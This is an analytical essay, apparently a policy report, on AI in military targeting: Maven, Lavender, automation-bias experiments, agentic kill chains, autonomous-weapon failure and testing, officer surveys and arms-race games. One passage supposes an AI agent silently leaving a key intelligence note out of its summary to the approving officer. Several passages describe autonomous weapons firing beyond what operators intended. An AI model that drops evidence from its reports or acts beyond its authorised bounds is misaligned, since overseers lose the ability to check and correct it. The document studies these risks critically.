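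Central Command may have started to change this. It has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a thin source for an important claim. But the military kept using Maven. The Pentagon made it a formal "program of record" in March, which is meant to secure its funding, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). That article criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. The Air Force, however, quickly restricted Patriot in 2003. That contrast supports the suspicion that armed forces restrict a machine sooner when it kills their own people, although the two systems and wars differ in many other ways.

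People had listed the Minab site long before the software recommended it, but in an earlier case software apparently found a target that people had overlooked. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander made the decision to attack, but would not have faced that decision if Maven had not detected the vehicle.

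Shabibi also studied early AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which undercuts a common argument for the technology. The finding does not establish that the software caused the rise in deaths, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### Israel's lists in Gaza

Israel's military has used a program called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which reportedly recommends buildings to attack, and another called Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, alleged in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that Lavender was wrong about roughly 10 percent of them and that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack.

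The military acknowledged that Lavender exists, but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said its systems help human analysts without replacing them. It dismissed the figures as "baseless in fact". Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the officers are anonymous and the military has not published records of how long its reviews took. The Cove argues that the checks were either too weak for the pace or too poorly documented to pass an independent review.

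If the allegation is accurate, a shortage of staff does not explain the 20-second checks. Checking 37,000 names at that speed takes about 206 hours. Spending 200 seconds on each would take about 2,056 hours, which 20 people working eight-hour days could finish in 13 days. At the alleged error rate, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The army must have regarded the review as close to a formality if it kept the checks that short to save a small team less than two weeks of work.

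Software can also influence what people think is worth attacking. The Cove cites Peter Layton, who wrote for RUSI that AI gives more weight to what is easy to quantify and encourages its users to act. A ranked list makes every person on it look like a task still to be done, and nobody makes a similar list of people the army has decided to leave alone.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. An early experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), gave 80 students a simulated flight task. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it missed, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same problems. When the aid recommended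 an action that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The missed problems are the closer parallel to Minab, where the danger came from something no system flagged.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments on simulated decisions to kill, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants played a drone operator. They briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say whether an image shown again was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer, and participants could change their own before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

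Changing an uncertain answer was reasonable, because participants could not know that the robot was guessing. The result is still troubling for targeting, where a reviewer usually can't tell how good a particular recommendation is. However, the participants were not soldiers and could not consult a lawyer or ask for another image.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a much larger sample, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short familiarization course could make them worse reviewers than no course.

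Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the machine's may help. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI misled participants more when they saw it before judging for themselves. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Answering first seems to reduce the problem without removing it. It also takes time that a fast campaign may not allow.

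None of these experiments tested trained targeting staff at work. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a closer example, and they also trusted a wrong label, but we cannot estimate from two accidents how often trained people catch a machine's mistakes.

### When an agent does several steps

In the systems described so far, people mostly decided what to look for and which data to trust. An AI agent can take over some of that. It is a language model connected to tools. It plans steps, carries them out, checks the results and continues until its checks indicate that the goal is complete. In Davidovic (2026), *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to find which one. The agent searches the sensor data, finds a color that matches the hostage's clothing in three camera feeds, and gives a probable answer.

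Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that such agents take initiative and interpretation away from people. An agent decides which sensor to use next, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a human. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks, the agent decides what the mismatch means, and the officer may see only its conclusion. Davidovic believes that human judgment then has too little effect to meet the standards governments have proposed, at least where agents combine data or manage a battle in ways that lead to killing.

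Errors can also accumulate from step to step. Suppose an agent finds an object, matches it to earlier reports, identifies it, checks for civilians and ranks it. If each of the five steps is right 98 percent of the time, the errors are independent and every step matters, the whole chain is right about 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 targets, about 96 would be processed with at least one mistake. An officer who checks only the last step would miss most of those mistakes.

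An agent could equally check targets with unusual thoroughness. It could have searched for the name of every building on the Minab list, found the school's website and asked for a human decision. It could also record each step so that a reviewer could trace its conclusions. But it might have judged the 2019 note unreliable and left it out of its summary, and the approving officer would have had no sign that the note existed. The value of the officer's approval depends heavily on whether the officer can see what the agent discarded.

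The Pentagon wants these systems. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such agents have got in practice, and there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, an existing system of this general kind, is built around a language model. Albergotti wrote in March that language models were a long way from making targeting decisions. They have improved quickly since, so that judgment may prove wrong.

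### Whether approval is control

The first argument for human approval is that a person can refuse a strike, which nobody can do when software attacks on its own. A reviewer may know that a ceasefire is near, recognize a street or find a recommendation odd. The commander who approves the strike is also still bound by the law, and so has a reason to ask questions. People bomb the wrong buildings without software too. Lewis said that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and argued that the biggest risk, whether a human or a machine decides, is that nobody checks the results afterward.

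Critics reply that the power to refuse means little without the time or information to use it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, said in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that a supervisor surrounded by screens comes to depend on the system they are supposed to oversee. Reviewers may also have to explain why a valid target they rejected escaped, but can point to the machine's recommendation if they approve a bad one.

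The critics are right that approving the machine's choice in 20 seconds, on its evidence alone, amounts to delegating the decision. They are less convincing when the reviewer has half an hour, separate intelligence and a lawyer. Both cases are officially classed as "human in the loop", so outsiders learn almost nothing from the label.

An army could test how much control its reviewers have by slipping targets it knows to be wrong into their lists during exercises and counting how many they catch. The share of real recommendations they reject is a weaker measure, because a low figure could mean either good software or inattentive reviewers. The Cove proposes safeguards that include a second officer for riskier strikes and a legal adviser who checks whether evidence "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful. It also calls for reviews after each strike that record which model made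 the recommendation.

These checks would make approval more meaningful, but they take time. With ten reviewers and 1,000 targets, requiring a second opinion on every target cuts the time for each review from 14.4 minutes to 7.2, unless the army adds staff or strikes fewer targets. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If superiors judge a commander by the number of targets struck, the commander has little reason to accept checks that slow the strikes.

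## Why officers and institutions hold back

Attacking the wrong target harms the armed force that does it, even if nobody outside the force objects. The attack uses up a weapon, leaves the real target intact and may kill the force's own troops. An officer with no interest in the ethics of autonomous weapons can therefore have good reasons to leave the decision to attack to a human.

### What a failure can cost

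Scharre calls this problem operational risk and keeps it separate from law and morality. He assumes that an autonomous weapon normally fights lawfully, and examines what happens when it stops doing what its operator intended. An operator controls such a weapon by predicting where it will fail and correcting it when the prediction is wrong. The damage a failing weapon can do depends on its warhead, its range, how many munitions it carries and how long a person takes to step in.

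Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. The two real ones are the American HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, and the Harpy, which searches for one. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. Suppose all four use the same seeker, and it starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong attacks before a person can step in |
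|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks before each attack | Many hours | One, if a person approves it |
| Drone that attacks on its own | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The Harpy is more dangerous than the HARM because it has more time to encounter something it should not attack. The drone that attacks on its own is more dangerous than either, and the danger grows with fleet size. If an air force sent out 50 of these drones with four missiles each, a fault in their shared software could cause 200 wrong attacks before anyone corrected it. If the drones had to ask first, the people approving attacks would probably notice something odd after the first few. Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

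A person who approves each attack prevents this only if they don't simply trust the machine's label, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

A faulty weapon can cause trouble even without firing, because troops have to stay out of the area it patrols. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys its owner.

Autonomous weapons can also start fights that nobody ordered. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the weapon cannot come back. But a commander might send a reusable drone to patrol a disputed area before any shooting has begun, and if the drone is allowed to attack on its own, its software could in effect determine whether hostilities start. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example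 of a weapon that guards a border, mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. Commanders often move forces close to an enemy to threaten without fighting, and a weapon that might open fire by itself is badly suited to that.

### Why a good test result gives weak assurance

Testing should tell an army how often a weapon attacks the wrong thing, but rare errors take a great many trials to rule out. Suppose the weapon attacks a share f of the objects it should leave alone. The chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is

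(1 − f)ⁿ

To be 95 percent confident that f is below a certain level, testers need enough error-free trials to bring that chance under 5 percent.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Each product in Ukraine's 2026 trial of guidance software had three attempts. The trial measured how often drones hit valid targets, but not how often they would attack invalid ones.

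A rich military could run 3,000 trials, at least in simulation. But the arithmetic only holds if war resembles the tests, and an enemy will try to make sure that it does not. Imagine a weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 under test conditions. In war, one object in ten is something the testers never tried, such as a civilian truck that the enemy has fitted with dummy launch tubes, and the software gets 20 percent of these wrong. The overall error rate is then

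0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 21 times the rate in the tests. The testers did nothing wrong, but they measured a different situation. If the trick works, the enemy will also use it more often.

Conditions can change even without enemy action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how AI models can quickly lose accuracy outside their training data, even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. Engineers might train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe, and then find it performs poorly in the tropics or East Asia. Repeated tuning can make this worse by gradually fitting the software to the test site.

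Operators also cannot count on the software to flag inputs it can't identify reliably. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static as animals or objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues found in 2025 that such failures were still hard to detect because nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches its answer.

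Armies also use ordinary munitions in untested conditions, but a shell with a bad fuse usually fails to explode, which violates only the "always" demand. A classifier that fails may send a working warhead into the wrong target. Engineers can correct the classifier with new data from the front, as they do in Ukraine, but each update changes the weapon, so earlier trials become weaker evidence of how it will behave.

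If nobody can predict where a weapon will fail, the ability to correct it becomes more valuable. This is a practical reason to keep a communications link, apart from any moral objection to machines killing people. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, likewise describes the American preference for a human "on the loop" as "more than a normative one". But jamming can break the link, so officers who insist on having one at all times accept that some weapons will be useless when that happens.

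### Answering for a choice that software made

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts indicated an enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told the commander, "it was my decision and my responsibility".

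Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. The story could support the opposite conclusion, since experienced people with good equipment made the mistake. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, and expects autonomous weapons to work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But Ramos objects to letting a machine decide in a ruined street, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and holds that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment there. One bad decision by a human does little to support that prediction about technology. The contrast between open ocean and city street is sounder, because it depends on how many innocent people and confusing objects are nearby.

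The account is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos had weighed the reports and given the order, so taking the blame made sense to everyone involved. A platoon leader who releases an autonomous weapon would have to answer for a target they never saw. They could still be at fault for releasing it carelessly, but if they followed every rule and the software failed in a new way, they would be answering for something they could neither foresee nor stop.

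Military law and custom hold commanders responsible for what their units do, which makes blame hard to escape. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the second Patriot shootdown for a shot the system had fired in automatic mode. Lushenko (2026), a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, notes in *AI, trust, and the war room* that senior leaders could also lose their office or command if they are blamed for a failed war fought on a machine's advice.

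Fear of blame can make an officer more cautious than the army would like. In the earlier model, delegating stops being worthwhile once a wrong hit is more than 28 times as bad as a good hit is good. If the army puts that ratio at 10 but the officer puts it at 30 because a wrong hit could end their career, the officer won't let the weapon attack when the army would want it to. An officer judged by the number of targets struck has the opposite incentive.

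*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that people generally blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act. That would favor caution, but the US Navy has not always assigned blame this way. It relieved the captain of the Stark, who had failed to defend the ship, and later gave the captain of the Vincennes a medal for service in command. The captain of the Gettysburg lost the job after firing on American jets. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but an officer who studied them might conclude that careers depend mostly on whether Americans die.

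### What officers, cadets and soldiers say

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked more than 800 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019 whether they would deploy in a team with robots at four levels of independence. The vast majority would deploy if a human controlled every function, or if the robot could perform only some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within a set area, the share who were willing or somewhat willing fell to 51.7 percent. Only 13.2 percent were clearly willing to serve with a robot that could use force fully independently.

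Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority of cadets would refuse to deploy with the most independent robot. In their breakdown, 48.2 percent of army, 50 percent of air force and 41.9 percent of navy cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, which averages about 47 percent when weighted by group size. Reluctance was the most common answer, but the claimed majority seems to include at least some undecided cadets.

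The cadets' reasons were mostly practical. About 86 percent rated accurate targeting as an important concern, 83 percent safety, 75.5 percent loss of human control, and 59.4 percent accountability. Only 26.5 percent thought lower costs were important, although planners often promote the savings. Nearly all the cadets were aged 18 to 24, and none had commanded anyone in combat, so they may have underestimated how much they would later worry about blame.

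American officers with far more experience have similar doubts. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the military trains many of its future generals and admirals. Each officer read one scenario and rated their trust in the technology and their support for using it. The scenarios differed in whether AI helped with battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. Trust fell furthest when a machine oversaw strategic decisions, to 18.8 percent below its level in a neutral scenario.

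Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight about 6.5 percent more than the neutral scenario, and significantly more than they trusted it, so distrust may not stop adoption. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they don't personally favor. A survey that measures only trust will therefore overstate how much officers would resist an order to use such weapons.

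Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a related experiment in which nearly 100 officers each rated nine randomly varied scenarios. Their trust dropped sharply when a system carried out lethal strikes autonomously, and rose when the system was more precise, caused fewer civilian deaths, protected friendly troops and complied with international law. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", treating extra accuracy as a partial substitute for that human.

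Lushenko then gave the survey to nearly 500 student officers at American universities. They were more trusting than their future commanders, and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed most to the mission. Their greater familiarity with computers might explain this, but so might never having seen the consequences of misidentifying a target.

Ordinary soldiers disagree widely about lethal autonomous weapons. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed soldiers, mostly American, after field exercises and online in 2023 and 2024. Among the 88 who answered open-ended questions about these weapons, some would never use one and others would let AI identify, select and attack targets. Most of their worries, such as battery life, weather and breakdowns, would apply to any new equipment. They also wanted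 emergency stops and independent test results.

Some of these soldiers asked for at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from enemy, while others wanted no chance at all of hitting their own side. A system that met the 90 percent standard could still mark five out of 50 friendly vehicles as hostile. In a separate questionnaire, 22 soldiers said they would need an AI to report 70 to 80 percent confidence, on average, before they acted on its output. That sample is tiny, and a reported confidence of 80 percent does not mean the AI is right 80 percent of the time.

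The most recent survey of serving officers suggests that some of their caution is fading. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 Finnish officers on the general staff course between 2023 and 2025, most of whom had served for 10 to 15 years. Many insisted that a human must remain responsible for lethal force. But when asked whether AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring, most of the autumn 2025 respondents wanted to use it as widely as possible, partly because they thought limits would help an adversary.

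Different officers took the course each year, so the change may reflect who enrolled. Officers also had to assume that each use was legal and that other NATO countries had approved something similar, which removed two common reasons for caution. And an officer can want AI in most military work but refuse to let it choose whom to kill.

### What the public might punish

Politicians and generals may also hold back because they expect voters to object. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how widely people do object by surveying 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. In January 2026, respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

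Respondents in every country gave their lowest rating to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but the average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People who thought AI would benefit society were much more supportive of its military use, and people who accepted military force more readily were somewhat more supportive. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions hardly affected support for military AI in general, but it reduced support for the fully autonomous system.

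These figures suggest that fielding such a weapon would do modest political damage. But the question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive one would have met more opposition from people with moral objections. The survey also took place a month before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab. Peacetime opinion is a poor guide to how voters would react to photographs of children killed by a weapon that nobody was controlling.

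Public opposition to autonomous weapons depends heavily on how the question is worded. Galliott and Wyatt recount an earlier American study by Horowitz in which opposition fell from 48 to 27 percent when the weapons were described as protecting American troops and working better than remote-controlled ones. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). A government that wants such weapons can choose the more favorable description, but it will have less influence over how they are described after an accident.

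### Weapons that armed forces withdrew or restricted

Decisions about real weapons are better evidence than survey answers about hypothetical ones, but each commonly cited decision has more than one possible explanation.

| Weapon | What happened | Sign of caution | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | The US Navy retired it in the 1990s | It might have hit a neutral ship | The Soviet fleet was no longer the same threat |
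| Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition (LOCAAS) | The Pentagon tested it but never fielded it | Leaders feared unintended attacks | Cost |
| SWORDS ground robot | The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007 and made little use of them | Its gun had moved without a command | It was an immature machine under remote control |
| Brimstone missile | Britain added laser guidance in 2008 | A person could now pick out the exact target | The enemy had changed from tank columns to insurgents |
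| Patriot | The US Air Force took over each decision to fire in 2003 | It had shot down friendly aircraft | Few Iraqi missiles remained to threaten anyone |

The Tomahawk and LOCAAS are the two most relevant American weapons because both could search for a target on their own. Caution is a more plausible reason for dropping LOCAAS than for retiring the Tomahawk, but budget papers from the time that gave the reasons would be stronger evidence than officials' recollections years later.

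SWORDS deserves much less weight than it gets in arguments about autonomy. A soldier drove this small tracked robot and fired its machine gun by remote control. In 2008 an Army official mentioned that the gun had moved when it shouldn't have, and reports spread that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq. The Army later explained that the movements had happened during earlier testing and that the robots were still in Iraq. The episode suggests that troops won't rely on an armed machine that moves unpredictably, whether a person or software chooses the targets.

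The British Brimstone missile is a better example. The original version could use its radar to search an area for armored vehicles after launch. That suited a war against massed tanks, but in Iraq and Afghanistan British rules required much more certainty about what a missile would hit. The Royal Air Force therefore paid for a version that a person could guide onto a particular target with a laser, and it kept the radar mode. The air force was willing to pay to put a person back into the decision for as long as the kind of war required it.

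Commanders restricted an autonomous mode on both Brimstone and Patriot but kept the weapons. Such restrictions are easy to reverse. They are also easy to overlook, because a mode that crews never switch on may leave no public trace, unlike a canceled program, which leaves a record in the budget.

### Careers, habits and human error

Some reluctance may come from concern about status more than doubts about how well the machines work. Officers gain status from commanding people and making difficult decisions, and software that chooses targets threatens both. More than half of the Australian cadets thought damage to command authority was an important risk. Galliott and Wyatt also warn that a lieutenant who dislikes a robot can leave it behind, regardless of doctrine.

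Familiarity also matters. In an account of the war-college survey, Lushenko cites a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that troops under fire preferred support from crewed aircraft to support from drones. A human pilot controlled the weapons in both cases, so the troops were not reacting to software control. They may have thought that a pilot overhead could see more or cared more. Drone operators disputed the findings. Galliott and Wyatt likewise found that a minority of cadets objected to robots no more independent than equipment the Australian forces already used.

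A second reply is that people make terrible decisions too. Ramos's platoon shot its own side, and planners working from old data put the school in Minab on a target list. Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes, writing that its crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. They overstate the case, because Aegis had the right altitude but could not identify the type of aircraft.

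None of this shows that software would make fewer mistakes than people. To show that, a study would have to compare their error rates on the same targets under the same conditions, and count the rare failures that affect a whole fleet at once.

An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, argues that the speed of future combat will probably cancel out whatever modest advantage humans have in making decisions. Officers under pressure would approve decisions in bundles, defer too readily to the machine, or change its settings without permission. If so, requiring human decisions may slow an army down without giving it the benefit of human judgment. But the argument applies to fighting at machine speed, and much of war is slower.

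Officers who hold back because the weapons are not accurate enough should become less reluctant as the machines improve. If an officer demands 95 percent accuracy, engineers can try to achieve it. Shared faults and unfair blame are harder to remove by improving accuracy, since both remain when errors become rare. Better machines can even make people check less carefully, because a crew that has seen a weapon choose correctly 500 times will not look very hard at the next target. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

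### How to tell the reasons apart

Officers may refuse to use an autonomous weapon because they doubt that it works, fear being blamed if it fails, or dislike the change. Their reason will probably affect how they respond to new circumstances.

| Reason for refusing | If the weapon proves more accurate | If superiors accept the blame for its errors | If officers train with it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
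| Doubt about performance | Reluctance falls | Little change | Depends on how well it works |
| Fear of blame | Falls somewhat, as errors become rarer | Falls sharply | Little change |
| Habit or status | Little change | Little change | Falls if the problem was unfamiliarity |

Existing surveys offer only hints about why officers hold back. Lushenko found that officers with more education trusted military AI less, which suggests that ignorance alone doesn't explain their reluctance. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were better at judging when to rely on an algorithm. Military training may have taught them this skill, but the study could not prove that, and West Point may attract people who already have it. The cadets' trust seems to have depended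 more on the algorithm's performance than a general dislike of machines would predict.

A more direct experiment would put experienced officers in a realistic exercise and randomly vary the weapon's track record, who would be held responsible for a mistake, and how much the officers had practiced with the weapon. Researchers could then count how often the officers switched on the autonomous mode, instead of asking how they felt about it. Armed forces could learn even more from their own logs by checking whether crews use the mode more after a good month, and whether they stop using it after an accident anywhere in the fleet or only after one of their own.

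Even without an experiment, Ukraine may soon provide some evidence of how reluctant officers are to let AI choose whom to attack. Its reported ban on AI in the final stage of attacks on people makes it hard to tell what officers there would choose for themselves. If the government lifts the ban and units still have pilots choose each person they attack, the officers' own reluctance must be substantial. If the units switch to AI within weeks, the ban was the main thing holding them back.

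## How rivalry and political leaders change the choice

A government that would rather keep people in charge of attacks may still drop its limits on autonomous weapons if it expects an enemy to ignore similar limits. Political leaders can also push an armed force to adopt these weapons faster than some of its officers and suppliers want, and they often cite the same enemy as the reason.

### Two games

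Suppose two rival states each choose between giving their weapons the authority to kill and keeping that authority with people. Delegating makes a force faster but causes more mistaken attacks. Each state could plausibly rank the four possible outcomes in either of two ways.

| Outcome | Rank in the race | Rank in the trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state delegates | 1st | 2nd |
| Neither delegates | 2nd | 1st |
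| Both delegate | 3rd | 3rd |
| Only the rival delegates | 4th | 4th |

In the race, delegating is best for each state whatever its rival does. A state that delegates gets its first choice instead of its second if the rival keeps human control, and its third instead of its fourth if the rival delegates too. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states delegate and end up worse off, by their own ranking, than if neither had.

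In the trust game, also called an assurance game, each state's first choice is that neither delegates. A state holds back if it expects its rival to hold back, but delegates if it expects the rival to delegate, because the worst outcome is to be the only slow one. Two governments that prefer human control can therefore both give it up just because each suspects the other will. An outsider who saw that both armed forces had autonomous weapons could not tell whether their leaders had preferred human control.

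### What turns one game into the other

The rankings depend on how much speed is worth and how much harm the weapons' errors do. In an invented example, a state gains 6 if it alone delegates and loses 10 if only its rival does. Whenever a state delegates, it also loses e from its own weapons' errors. If both delegate, the speed advantages cancel, but each loses another 2 because their machines may escalate a fight. If neither delegates, each gets zero.

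A state that delegates alone gets 6 − e, which is better than zero if e is below 6. If its rival has delegated, the state gets −e − 2 by delegating and −10 by not delegating, so delegating is better if e is below 8.

| Cost of errors (e) | Best choice if the rival keeps control | Best choice if the rival delegates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Delegate | Delegate | Race |
| Between 6 and 8 | Keep control | Delegate | Trust game |
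| Above 8 | Keep control | Keep control | Restraint without trust |

Better weapons can therefore leave both states worse off. If e is 7 and the states trust each other, neither delegates and each gets 0. If engineers then cut e to 5, the trust game becomes a race, both states delegate, and each gets −7.

A bigger speed advantage has the same effect. With e at 7, raising both the gain from being ahead and the loss from being behind by 20 percent produces a race, while lowering both by 20 percent makes restraint best whatever the rival does. So the game can differ from one weapon to another. When hunting individual people in a town, speed helps little and errors are very damaging, so restraint may not need much trust. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles fits neither game well, because a navy gains from having one whatever its rival does, and two navies with such guns are not obviously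 worse off than two without them.

Trust is easier if each side can check what the other is doing. In the trust game with e at 7, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is delegating is below one half. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) explains why that chance is hard to estimate. American and Soviet negotiators could agree on rules for counting nuclear weapons, but nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. Almost any weapon could have autonomous functions, and a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspecting the software would not remove all the uncertainty either, because *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no method of verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation.

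In the race, knowing that the rival is holding back doesn't change a military's choice, because delegating alone is still the best outcome. Quick detection can change it by shortening a cheater's lead. Suppose e is 3, which produces a race. If the rival would notice within a week and switch on its own autonomous mode, being ahead might be worth only 2 instead of 6. Cheating would then bring a loss of 1, and the race would become a trust game.

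But the rival can respond within a week only if it has already built and tested that mode, so even a state that hopes nobody will delegate has a reason to develop the weapon.

These games leave out motives that don't depend on the rival's choice. Jamming gives Ukraine a reason to delegate even if a human pilots every Russian drone. Sauer thinks the main motive for autonomy is arguably to complete an attack at machine speed. That motive fits missile defense and air combat better than the small drones in Ukraine, whose makers mostly want to get past jammers.

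### When machines answer machines

The loss of 2 for mutual delegation may be far too low. Sauer quotes a 2004 warning from the physicist Jürgen Altmann that autonomous weapons on both sides would create "strong pressures for fast attack". A commander who believes the enemy's machines could win in the opening seconds has a reason to strike first, and so does the enemy's commander.

Escalation could also begin without anyone intending to attack. If two navies' drones patrol the same strait, one side's software might mistake a sharp turn for an attack and fire. The other side's software might then fire back and alert the drones nearby. If each response takes ten seconds, the two sides could make 30 moves in five minutes, while their leaders are still finding out what happened. Stock exchanges responded to flash crashes with automatic trading halts, but two hostile navies have no higher authority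 that could impose a halt on both.

Such a fight would have physical limits. Drones run out of weapons, distant missiles take minutes to arrive, and a gun that fires only at incoming missiles can't widen a war. The danger is much greater if the machines are allowed to attack ships, launchers or headquarters and can call on others to join in. Horowitz told Schneider that he was not terribly worried about a rogue American drone swarm, because the military tests its weapons and an accountable person would have to activate the swarm. Those safeguards address the risk of one faulty swarm better than the risk that two reliable swarms will misinterpret each other's actions.

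Fear of escalation doesn't always make restraint more likely. Suppose e is 3 and the extra loss from mutual delegation rises from 2 to 8. If both states delegate, each now gets −11, slightly worse than the −10 it would get by being the only one to hold back. So each state wants to delegate if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other delegates. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to commit first so that the other has to give way.

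### What wargames have found

Players behaved somewhat like this in a wargame that RAND, an American research organization, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. They directed crewed and uncrewed forces through an imagined future conflict and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. They changed the level of autonomy to show resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, who led the study, had also designed games about the dangers of trusting AI too much, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

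RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. For example, a captain may recognize that a ship turning away is offering a way out, while software may register only a change of course. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan adds that machines will have to deter one another as well as people.

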